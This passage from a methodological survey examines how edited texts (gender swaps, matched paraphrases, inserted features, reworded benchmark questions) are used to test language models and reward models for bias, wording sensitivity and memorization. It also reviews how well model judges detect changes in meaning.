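A simple average keeps the ranking of the texts but distorts the probabilities. Suppose 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals in the training data are men, and everything in a biography except gender suggests an 80% chance that it describes a paralegal. Under the assumptions of Matton and colleagues, the model puts the probability of paralegal at 17% for the male version and 99% for the female one, which average to 58%. To get 80%, the tester has to weight the male version 23% and the female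 version 77%, the shares of men and women among training biographies with the same content.

Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works only if the editor edits equally well for every value of the shortcut. If changing a man to a woman takes a few natural substitutions but the reverse requires awkward rewording, the more fluent version will get too much weight. Errors that depend on the direction of the edit are also a problem for the double-rewrite method. The researchers use equal weights instead if one value typically receives more than 80% of the total, or if either of two other checks fails.

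Exact edits gave identical averaged predictions when the same mathematics solutions were tested with three different mixtures of opinions, because swapping the opinion sentence removes all trace of the original opinion. The rewritten biographies kept slight traces of the original gender. Across three mixtures of men and women, their AUROC varied only from 0.912 to 0.913 with equal weights, and from 0.921 to 0.930 with estimated weights. For gender, which has clear markers, carefully checked rewrites came close to exact edits.

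### Adding a feature compared with removing it

He and colleagues had two models rate the edits from 50 pairs of responses. A score of 10 means the edit added or removed the feature and changed almost nothing else. Direct rewriting makes the change without first checking for the feature or finding the relevant phrases.

| Method | Judge | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewriting | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
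| Direct rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Editing around phrases | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Editing around phrases | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Random edit | GPT-5-mini | 3.17 | 1.82 |
| Random edit | GPT-4.1-mini | 3.33 | 4.21 |

With direct rewriting, additions scored 1.4 points higher than removals under one judge and 1.0 higher under the other. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, each difference would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. When the model edited around phrases, the gap shrank to 0.3, which could easily be due to chance.

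One printed example suggests why adding a feature can be easier than removing it. The feature is answering the question directly before giving context, and the question is why cattle can fly. The editing model added the feature to one response by putting "No—cattle cannot fly." at the start. To remove it from another response, the model had to rewrite the first two sentences so that the answer came after the explanation. But in other examples the feature had its own phrase or sentence, and the model removed it with a single deletion.

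The edits added features to lower-scored responses and removed them from higher-scored ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between adding and removing. The higher-scored responses may also show the feature in several places. Direct rewriting doesn't check that a response has the feature, and a model can't remove a feature that isn't there, though it can add one. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the edits. GPT-4.1-mini agreed on the direction of the gap, but the two judges differed by more than 2 points on random removals. Model judges can also miss changes in meaning.

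An edit with a high quality score can still change more than the tester intended. The response about cattle originally contained the muddled phrase "While they have wings or the ability to fly". Adding four words put the correct answer first but also made it much clearer, and the reward rose by 2.7. The clarity, rather than the order, may have caused the increase.

The add-remove gap is therefore only weak evidence for insertion. A stronger reason to use exact insertion is that deleting the added words restores the original text, so the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates are the same and there is no rewriting error to correct. Tests of length could use insertion more often. One illustration from He and colleagues lengthens the response "You can expect around 70% accuracy" by adding a sentence that restates it. But this makes the response repetitive as well as longer, so a penalty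 for repetition could hide a preference for length.

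## Patient gender swaps compared with harmless paraphrases

A program that swaps "he" for "she" doesn't make the stray corrections that GPT-4o made when it rewrote responses. But a model may still change its answer after the swap for reasons unrelated to gender, because many models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace measured how much of an apparent gender effect this sensitivity could explain.

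The experiment used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, leaving out those in which gender could affect the right answer. One version of each question had every gendered term swapped. In another, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of tokens. The table gives the flip rates of two models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if gender swaps had no more effect than paraphrases.

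| Model | Gender swapped | Paraphrased | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

General sensitivity to wording could account for most of the smaller model's changed answers, since the paraphrases changed about 130 and the gender swaps about 137. The 14.9% alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses gender where it shouldn't. The larger model changed fewer answers, but the gender swaps had a significantly larger effect on it than the paraphrases, by about 13 questions. The paper's abstract mentions only the smaller model.

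### Why a one-word edit can still be unclean

Yang and colleagues take their explanation from research on causal inference. A text conveys a patient's gender through words, so a tester who changes "man" to "woman" also changes how common the word is, which words usually appear near it and how it fits the rest of the sentence. They call this a compound treatment, an intervention that changes other things along with the factor of interest. Changing only the pronouns, or adding "gender: female", would also change the patient's gender, but with different side effects. The effect of gender is therefore defined only once the tester specifies how the text expresses it.

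Medical trials can have the same problem. If some people in an exercise trial swim and others lift weights, the result averages two treatments that may work differently. A minimal edit has fewer side effects than a larger one, but even a one-word edit has some.

Researchers can define the intervention more narrowly, check that its effect is stable across several versions, or estimate its average effect over those versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging to test whether the targeted edit changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size.

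Comparing gender swaps with harmless paraphrases controls for general sensitivity to wording, but it doesn't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the particular words that express it. A tester could address this more directly by stating the patient's gender in several ways, with pronouns, "28F", a first name and the word "woman", and checking whether the answers change in the same direction each time.

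### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

Yang and colleagues make their main control, the matched paraphrase, in four steps:

1. A program counts the tokens that the targeted edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divides by the number of tokens in the original.
2. GPT-5.2 paraphrases the original, aiming to change the same share.
3. The program measures the result and reports it to GPT-5.2, which tries again until it is within 0.5 percentage points of the target, for up to 50 attempts.
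4. If every attempt misses, the program keeps the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

One patient, who gives her age and gender as "28F", asks why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one of the 58 tokens in her message, or 1.7%. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "somewhat intense ache".

Larger edits are much harder to match with paraphrases. An edit that made the same message more expressive required 222 token changes, or 383% of the original length, and the best paraphrase reached only 245%. Across the medical messages that Yang and colleagues tested, 196 of the 200 paraphrases for gender edits were within the tolerance. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases were within it, and the rest fell short by 27 points on average.

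Matching the paraphrase to the gender swap in size matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on whether a patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of the whole message would therefore make the swap look harmless.

They also tried a simpler control, adding the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." at the start. Its length doesn't depend on the size of the targeted edit. The sentence may also be relevant, since a patient with a relative nearby may be safer at home. The sentences they used for other datasets, such as "This patient record has been reviewed.", avoid that problem.

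### Flip rate, divergence and the paired test

A flip rate counts only changes in the final answer. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same and the flip rate misses the change. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities *P* before the edit and *Q* after it, let *M* be their average. Then

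JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*k*) log₂(*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*k*) log₂(*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*))

where each sum runs over the possible answers *k*. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions have no possible answer in common.

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Answer changes | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | no | 0.021 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | yes | 0.007 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | yes | 0.714 |

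The first two rows both have a shift of 0.10, but the row where the answer changes has the smaller divergence because the measure gives more weight to shifts in probabilities near 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares *Q* with *P* directly and has no upper limit. Calculating either measure requires the model's probabilities, which the developers of some commercial models don't provide.

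To test an edit, Yang and colleagues calculate the divergence between each original text and its targeted edit, and between the original and its paraphrase. They subtract the paraphrase's divergence from the targeted edit's and test whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are so close that any edit changes the answer, which raises both divergences.

A flip rate is calculated over a whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues use a different test for it. They draw 1,000 random samples of the cases, with repeats allowed, and calculate both flip rates on each. The p-value is the share of samples in which the targeted edit did not have the higher rate.

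### What MedPerturb tested and claimed

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared how medical students and language models respond to edited patient cases. For the part on gender and style, they took 100 cases from two sources, summaries of cancer patients with their questions and health questions posted on Reddit. Llama-3-8B edited each case in four ways:

- It swapped the patient's gender.
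- It removed all signs of gender.
- It made the patient sound uncertain, with phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe".
- It made the language more colorful, with words such as "wow" and "really".

Four models and 36 medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in to be seen, and needed tests or other resources. No student saw two versions of the same case.

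Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is how much one can learn about the answer to the edited case from the answer to the original. Mutual information was significantly higher for the students than for the models on nearly every comparison. They concluded that gender and style edits affect models more than they affect people, potentially because the models rely on those cues. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, told MIT News that follow-up work had found models to be "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

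In another part of the study, however, when GPT-4 turned cases into conversations or summaries, the students changed their recommendations considerably more than the models did. After reading summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often.

The students serve as a control in this design, showing how much an edit ought to matter. A paraphrase control would instead show how much a model reacts to edits in general. Because different students read each version, the differences between versions also include disagreement between readers. This should make the students look less stable, so it can't explain why they scored higher.

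However, part of the gap between students and models could come from using mutual information as the measure. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer after an edit. Its mutual information is only 0.08 bits because its answers hardly vary. A student who says "yes" for half the patients and changes 20% of the answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.28 bits and so looks more stable despite changing far more answers. The models in MedPerturb did give nearly constant answers, almost never recommending that patients manage at home and almost always recommending tests or other resources.

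### The reanalysis of MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests on two Llama 3.1 models, this time with paraphrases as controls. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. To limit false alarms across the 12 combinations of edit and question, they required a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colorful language on the 8B model. For the question about managing at home, the table shows the flip rate after each edit minus the flip rate after the control, in percentage points. There were 100 cases, so each point represents one case.

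| Edit | 8B, minus paraphrase | 8B, minus fixed sentence | 70B, minus paraphrase | 70B, minus fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gender removed | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Colorful language | 17 | 26 | 2 | 10 |

The gender edits had no clear effect compared with either control. The style edits changed many more answers than the fixed sentence did, but they also changed far more text, typically more than half of the tokens. Most of that difference disappeared when the control was a paraphrase of similar size. The paraphrases for the style edits often changed less text than intended, which strengthens the negative results but makes the positive result for colorful language a little less certain.

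The figure of 5 in 120 makes the effects look rarer than they were, because the five measures describe the same outputs. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 2 showed significant effects.

Yang and colleagues also compared each edit's effect with the random variation in the model's answers when it was asked the same question ten times. Here, 14 of the 24 combinations showed a significant effect, including gender swaps on two of the three questions for the 70B model. Only 2 of the 14 were also significant in the paraphrase test. The tests use different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference.

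The reanalysis weakens the claim that the models relied specifically on gender or style cues. It doesn't contradict the comparison with people, since a model that overreacts to every rewording is more fragile than a student who doesn't. The reanalysis covers only two of the four original models. Gourabathina and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, and the MedPerturb website doesn't mention the reanalysis.

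### What the method can detect

As a check, Yang and colleagues asked the models "Is this patient male?" before and after a gender swap. The swap changed 87% of the 8B model's answers, 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect. The method can evidently detect an effect as large as the gender swap's, but this is little evidence that it can detect small ones.

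To study smaller effects, they ran simulations that added random shifts of known size to the models' real probabilities, imitating the targeted edit and general sensitivity to wording. On the question about coming in to be seen, Jensen–Shannon divergence detected moderate effects nearly every time. The flip rate and mutual information detected them hardly more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. On the question about resources, where the 8B model had answered "yes" for 99 of 100 patients, mutual information never detected an effect of any size.

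The simulated edits were equally likely to raise or lower the probability of "yes", so they show how well the tests detect erratic changes, but not how well they detect a consistent bias against one group.

Like the flip rate, the divergence measures ignore the direction of a change. Suppose a paraphrase changes 7 of 100 recommendations from treatment to no treatment and another 7 the opposite way, while changing men into women switches 14 of 100 from treatment to no treatment. Both edits have a flip rate of 14%, but only the gender swap leads the model to recommend treatment less often for women than for men. MedPerturb records each patient's original gender, so the reanalysis could have tested for this pattern, but it did not.

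### Gender bias in occupational biographies

Yang and colleagues did test direction on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked two Qwen3 models to identify the occupation. They measured the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". They then fitted

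Δ = *β* × *d* + error

where Δ is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds for the control text. The value of *d* is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for a swap from female to male, so a negative *β* means that the model is less inclined to say "professor" when the person is a woman.

For Qwen3-32B, *β* was about −0.5, far too large a shift to be explained by chance. If the model had been undecided between the two occupations, this shift would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the model was usually almost certain of its answer, so the shift rarely changed it. The gender swap's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's, a difference of about 31 biographies.

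Swapping gender in both directions is a good control. If the model's log-odds rise after any edit, they rise for swaps in both directions, and the increase cancels out of *β*. That may be why Yang and colleagues got nearly the same value with the fixed sentence as with the paraphrase. Swapping in both directions doesn't remove every difference between male and female wording, but it doesn't require assuming which paraphrases are harmless.

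A bias of this size could easily have gone unnoticed in MedPerturb, because an excess flip rate of 0.7 percentage points would amount to less than one of its 100 cases.

### Race in pain treatment and other decisions

Q-Pain, a 2021 dataset of 50 patient cases, tests whether a model denies pain treatment more often to some groups. The original study found significant differences in GPT-2 Large for 7 of 28 pairs of groups defined by race and gender. When Yang and colleagues repeated the study, they found significant differences for 5 pairs, and in 3 of those the model refused treatment to Asian men more often. For 4 of the 5 pairs, a matched paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of refusal. They take this as a reason to doubt that race caused the original differences.

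The paraphrase results alone don't show that general sensitivity to wording explains the gap between patient groups. Suppose a paraphrase raises the refusal rate by 3 points for every group, and the model refuses Asian men 3 points more often than Hispanic men. Both effects would be significant, but the paraphrase would not explain the gap, because the two original texts have the same wording apart from the patient's details. General sensitivity could explain the gap only if it affected the groups differently.

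Their regression on the same cases compares the effects directly. Changing a white patient to an Asian one made GPT-2 Large significantly less likely to recommend treatment when the control was the fixed sentence, but not when it was the matched paraphrase. Neither Qwen3 model showed a significant race effect against either control, but the estimates for those models are imprecise because there were only 50 cases.

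DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, shows why the direction of an effect can matter as well as its size. Changing a white person to a Black person in 70 scenarios raised the 70B Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 73%. None of the 14 changes of race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, but the tests compared only the size of the effects. If paraphrases raise the log-odds in some scenarios and lower them in others, their average effect could be close to zero, and the average of 1.00 for the race change would stand out clearly. The paper doesn't report that average for the paraphrases.

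### Whether a paraphrase is the right control

A paraphrase used as a control should not change the correct answer, but it may. An ache that is "fairly intense" may sound slightly worse than one that is "somewhat intense", which could justify recommending a visit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such shifts make the test stricter, because a gender effect must then exceed the effect of a real change in the symptoms.

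The paraphrases also match the gender swaps only in how much text they change. A paraphrase may alter a less important sentence than the gender swap does, or reflect a different writer's style. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases for MedPerturb, while Llama-3-8B wrote the targeted edits. The double-rewrite correction for reward models avoids this difference in style by having one model write both texts.

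In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) match the location of the edit instead. For each text, they make 20 control versions by substituting random words of the same token length in the same part of the text. This keeps the size and location of the edit similar, but a random word can damage the meaning much more than a paraphrase does.

They also measured background noise with 300 pairs of texts that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. About 5% of decisions changed, compared with an average of 2.2% after swaps of names and other demographic details. In financial decisions, changing an expert's credentials altered 22.6% of answers, and restating a fact in more positive or negative terms altered 20.4%. Their conclusion that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective is too strong, partly because they use one noise level for all 11 models. The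 steadiest models changed only about 1% of their decisions across all types of swap, so a 5% threshold could hide a real bias in them.

When the targeted edit adds a word, the control can be a neutral word added in the same place. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) add details about a person's identity to existing fairness tests, such as changing "female employee" to "older female employee". They compare the answers to each edited text and its original, and count separately how often the added detail turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often it does the reverse, because an average can hide changes that cancel out. A tester could also use "local female employee" as a control, to measure how much the model reacts to any added word. This control would be much closer to the test edit than a paraphrase is, though a single control word may have effects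 of its own.

The best control also depends on the question. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic measures of text quality detect contradictions. A language model rewrote one, two or three sentences in each of 500 passages, either to introduce errors such as contradictions or to paraphrase harmlessly. Both kinds of edit changed the same number of sentences. A measure passed only if it responded significantly more to the harmful edits than to the most heavily paraphrased passages.

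The scores below show how far each measure moved, in units of its normal variation between samples of human writing.

| Measure | Contradiction | Cause and effect reversed | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| CHORD, the team's own measure | 84.3 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

MAUVE responds to harmless paraphrases as strongly as it does to contradictions, so without the paraphrases it would seem to detect contradictions very well. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with a different editing model, to check that CHORD was not only responding to one model's writing style, and it still responded far more to contradictions than to paraphrases. They acknowledge that no harmless edit can match a contradiction in every respect, because a contradiction has to change what the text claims.

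A paraphrase suits this test because a good measure should respond more to a contradiction than to rewording. But in the medical tests, a gender swap should not change the answer. If a model changes as many answers after a gender swap as after a paraphrase, it may not be especially sensitive to gender, but its advice still changes with the patient's gender.

### What a non-significant difference leaves open

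The difference of 0.8 points on MedQA has a p-value of 0.272, which implies a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The true difference could lie between about −1.8 and 3.4 points. That range includes the 1.4 points found for the larger model, so the two results are compatible, even though only one is statistically significant.

The MedPerturb tests could miss an even larger difference. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 5 of 100 answers, with no case in common, the margin of error for the difference in flip rates is about 6 points. Yang and colleagues say their negative results mean only that they could not distinguish the edits from paraphrases.

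To rule out an effect, a tester must choose the smallest effect that would matter and show that the data exclude it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) applied this approach to job applications, loan requests and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons across five models was significant. Vohra and Ravikiran then tried to exclude effects as large as those in an earlier study of charitable aid, which were 0.090 points on a five-point rating scale and 0.067 positions in a ranking of four candidates.

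The ratings were enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study for hiring, loans and emergency cases. The rankings were enough only for hiring, and only after 12,000 more candidate placements were added to the original data. For loans and emergency cases, the upper limits on the ranking penalty were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as the earlier study's could still exist there.

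Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities to the emergency rankings to test whether their method could detect them. It measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, with a range of 0.33 to 0.62. It measured a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but the range of −0.07 to 0.22 includes zero, so the method could miss an effect that small.

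## Texts rewritten in full, and the checks on their meaning

In the tests of patient gender, paraphrases served as a control. Other researchers use paraphrases as the test. They reword a benchmark's questions and check whether models still answer correctly. If the score falls, the models may have relied on the published wording, but the rewording may also have made some questions harder or changed their correct answers.

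### Benchmark questions in new words

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, leaving the answer options unchanged. They then tested 34 models on the original questions and the paraphrases. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions for 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

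To measure the effect on scores, the researchers built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings at random for each question. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than on at least three quarters of the mixed versions. If the original wording were no easier than the others, only about a quarter of the models would be expected to do so. Accuracy across all models and benchmarks averaged about 59% on the originals and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

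The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overestimate what models can do. That follows only if the paraphrases kept the meaning and difficulty of the questions, and the team left manual checks to future work. The number of distinct answers to a question rose as they added paraphrases, which they take as a sign that the paraphrases were varied but faithful. But adding a paraphrase can never lower that number, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would raise it too. Average accuracy was the same on the first and fifth paraphrases, which suggests that the paraphrases were about equally hard, but all five came from the same prompt and could share a fault.

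The prompt for GPT-4o mini risked changing the meaning of some questions. It included an instruction to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question that asks which option is not true. It also included an instruction to complete sentence fragments, although many multiple-choice questions are fragments that the options are meant to finish. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, models choose the best continuation of a text. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites a reanalysis of another set of HellaSwag paraphrases, in which models that had not been exposed to the test still scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

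The stable rankings don't rule out faulty paraphrases, which would lower most models' scores and leave their order much the same. If models guess among the four options whenever a paraphrase is faulty, faults in about 14% of the paraphrases would explain the whole average drop. That rate seems high for GPT-4o mini, although the older paraphrasing program that Si and colleagues used had a higher one. Faulty paraphrases probably explain some of the drop, and someone would have to read a sample to find out how much.

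### Smaller drops in Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects from paraphrasing. They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, two of which Lunardi and colleagues had also used. GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase: one changed the vocabulary, one changed the sentence structure, and one had no such restriction. Other edits added typos, padding or extra context.

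The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

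A paraphrase changes far more text than a few typos do, yet it did much less harm. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be more robust to this kind of variation, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If the questions did become easier, the small drops could understate the models' sensitivity to wording.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.7 points at its lowest reasoning setting. Faulty paraphrases are an unlikely cause, because Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points on the same paraphrases. Testing several models on the same rewrites can therefore help distinguish a model's weakness from a fault in the text.

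Romanou and colleagues count an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to answer it. A language model judged 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and edit. Three experts also labeled samples of the four edits most likely to cause damage, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

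Brittlebench's results on rankings may conflict less with those of Lunardi and colleagues than they seem to. In Brittlebench, a single type of edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases, but any swap between two neighboring models counts as a change. Among 34 models, a Kendall's tau just above 0.9 still allows 28 of the 561 pairs to switch order. The 63% also covers every type of edit, including padding with quotation marks, which disturbed the rankings more than most.

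### One changed qualifier in a reworded passage

A judge that approves nearly every rewrite may be right, or it may be missing changes in meaning. Kaliutau tested this in November 2026 (*Same Change, Different Meaning*) by planting changes for judges to find. Each of 80 short passages received one edit that made a claim stronger or weaker. For example, one edit changed "roughly" to "exactly" in a passage about a mineral holding "roughly 1.5 percent water". Forty edits changed words such as "may" and "will", 29 changed a frequency or quantity such as "often" or "some", and 11 changed how precise a figure was.

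Four language models judged each edit under three conditions:

- In the bare condition, the passage was otherwise unchanged.
- In the rewrite condition, Gemma 4 31B had reworded every other sentence and copied the edited sentence exactly.
- In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same rewrites with an added instruction to check every claim, qualification, negation and frequency. It also told them to reject any change in certainty, even if the gist was the same.

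The judges saw the original passage each time, along with two control texts. One was the original with a heading added, which they should approve, and the other contradicted the original. They approved 909 of the 924 texts with a heading and rejected every contradictory text, so they could handle the easy cases.

The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the edited passage.

| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
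|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Among passages with a valid response in both conditions, rewording raised wrongful approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, and the checklist lowered them by 24 to 76 points. No judge approved the bare edit of a passage but rejected its rewrite. The missing responses could not have changed the direction of any effect.

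In some cases the judge identified the change and accepted it. One edit changed "often" to "always" in the claim that people often confuse familiarity with understanding. DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Across the four judges, only 26 of the 166 explanations for wrongly approved rewrites contained both the old and the new qualifier. The other 140 don't show whether the judge missed the change or treated it as too small to mention.

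DeepSeek's judgment of that edit is defensible. A single annotator chose all 80 edits, so the audit doesn't measure how many readers would agree that each one changes the meaning. Part of the checklist's effect probably comes from telling the judges which standard to apply.

A single model wrote all the rewrites, and it often changed more than it should have. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 contained a possible change in meaning beyond the planted one. These side edits can't justify the extra approvals, since they usually give a judge more reason to reject a passage. But they make the checklist result harder to interpret, because a judge may have rejected a rewrite for a side edit and missed the planted change.

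The audit also included no faithful full rewrites, which judges should approve, so a checklist that made judges reject every rewrite would have produced the same improvement. GLM showed a slight sign of excess strictness, approving 95% of the texts with a heading in the rewrite condition and 90% with the checklist. Kaliutau recommends adding valid paraphrases to measure how often the checklist makes judges wrongly reject a text.

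### Two standards for the same meaning

The audit and Brittlebench can both be right because they use different standards. If a question asks which mineral held the water, changing "roughly" to "exactly" doesn't affect the answer, so the rewrite meets Brittlebench's standard even though it fails Kaliutau's.

Kaliutau and Brittlebench also measure different rates. Kaliutau put an error into every passage, so the results show how often judges miss errors, but not how often rewriting models make them. Brittlebench estimates how often its edits cause errors, but that estimate depends on how many the judge catches. If its judge missed 78% of the errors, as DeepSeek did in the rewrite condition, the measured rate of 0.2% would be only 22% of the true rate. The true rate would then be about 0.9%, which is still low. The judge's actual miss rate may be quite different, since the audit didn't test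 the same judge, and a change that alters the correct answer is probably easier to notice than a changed qualifier.

The right standard for a rewritten text depends on what the test measures. For multiple-choice questions, it is usually enough to keep the answer and the information needed to reach it. A test of medical advice needs a stricter standard, because changing "the pain may return" to "the pain will return" could change the right recommendation.

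### Limits that a program can check

Weak checks on meaning are most harmful when a tester searches for edits that change a model's answer. As Kaliutau notes, Morris, Lifland and colleagues showed in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) that loose limits on how much an edit may alter a text's meaning can lead testers to accept edits that change it.

Searching for edits that change the model's answer raises the share of faulty edits, because edits that change a text's meaning are more likely to change the answer. Suppose 5% of the possible edits change the meaning and always change the model's answer, while the harmless edits change it 2% of the time. Of the edits that change the answer, 72% will be faulty. In a test without a search, such as that of Lunardi and colleagues, the share of faulty edits would stay at 5%.

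*VoirDire* tests how much model judges react to surface features such as length, and it uses a program to screen the rewrites. Each rewrite must keep all the numbers and the same count of negations, and it can't add web links. The program also checks length and word overlap, which is the number of distinct content words the two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A more concise version must have an overlap of at least 0.55 and be 55% to 92% as long as the original. A more verbose version must have an overlap of at least 0.60 and can be up to twice as long as the original.

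These checks exclude some bad rewrites. On one dataset of research papers, the rewrites failed the check on numbers, so the researchers used only simple layout changes there. But changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" would pass every check, because it keeps the number, adds no negation and replaces only one word.

In one published example, the checks also passed a rewrite that weakened a restaurant reviewer's praise. The reviewer writes "I love the outside patio and bar area", and the concise version calls them "nice". This change could matter because the judges' task is to predict the reviewer's star rating. The researchers acknowledge that the checks don't guarantee that the quality being judged stays the same.

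Opoku and Banahene needed the opposite limit on word overlap because they were testing whether models do better on the published wording of a question than on new wording. A rewrite too close to the original would hide the effect. For science questions from ARC-Challenge, they required an overlap below 0.80, and 12 first attempts failed. For mathematics problems from GSM8K, they had checked only that the rewrite wasn't identical to the original.

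When they later measured the overlap, 21 of the 200 GSM8K problems had a rewrite that scored 0.80 or higher. One rewrite changed only one word of nineteen, so that a 5% discount applied to a jacket instead of a bag. They recalculated the results without those 21 problems, and no model's estimate moved by more than 1.3 percentage points, so the shallow rewrites had little effect. Using the same overlap limit on both benchmarks would have caught them in advance.

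### Finding faulty rewrites from the models' answers

Models' answers can help identify faulty rewrites. If a rewrite has lost necessary information, several models should get it wrong after answering the original correctly. Opoku and Banahene rewrote each question in two ways and tested five open models. They counted the questions on which at least two models got the original right and both rewrites wrong, then compared this count with the number expected by chance.

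GSM8K had four such questions, close to the 3.4 expected by chance. ARC had three, compared with an expected 0.7. The rewrites of those three kept the necessary information, but the original questions were short or gave few clues, so small changes in wording could affect the choice. One rewrite was also ungrammatical because plural options followed "Included in the suspension system of a truck is the". Lunardi and colleagues could apply this test to their own data, and with 34 models it should detect faulty paraphrases much more reliably.

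As a control, Opoku and Banahene also wrote 100 new, unpublished questions and rewrote them in the same way. No model could have memorized these questions, so any difference in performance between the original wording and the rewrites estimates the effect of rewriting alone.

On the public benchmarks, the models scored between 2.5 points lower and 4.5 points higher on the published wording than on the rewritten one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences on the private questions were just as large. When the models answered the private science questions by writing the letter of an option, two of them scored 8.8 points higher on the first wording than on the rewritten one. On a public benchmark, a drop of that size could easily be mistaken for a sign of memorization.

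However, the control is imprecise because it had only 40 science questions. One of those two models, SmolLM2-1.7B, scored 8.8 points lower on the first wording when its answers were taken from the probabilities of the options instead of the letter it wrote. The researchers recommend a control set at least as large as the test set.

### Human ratings of edited research papers

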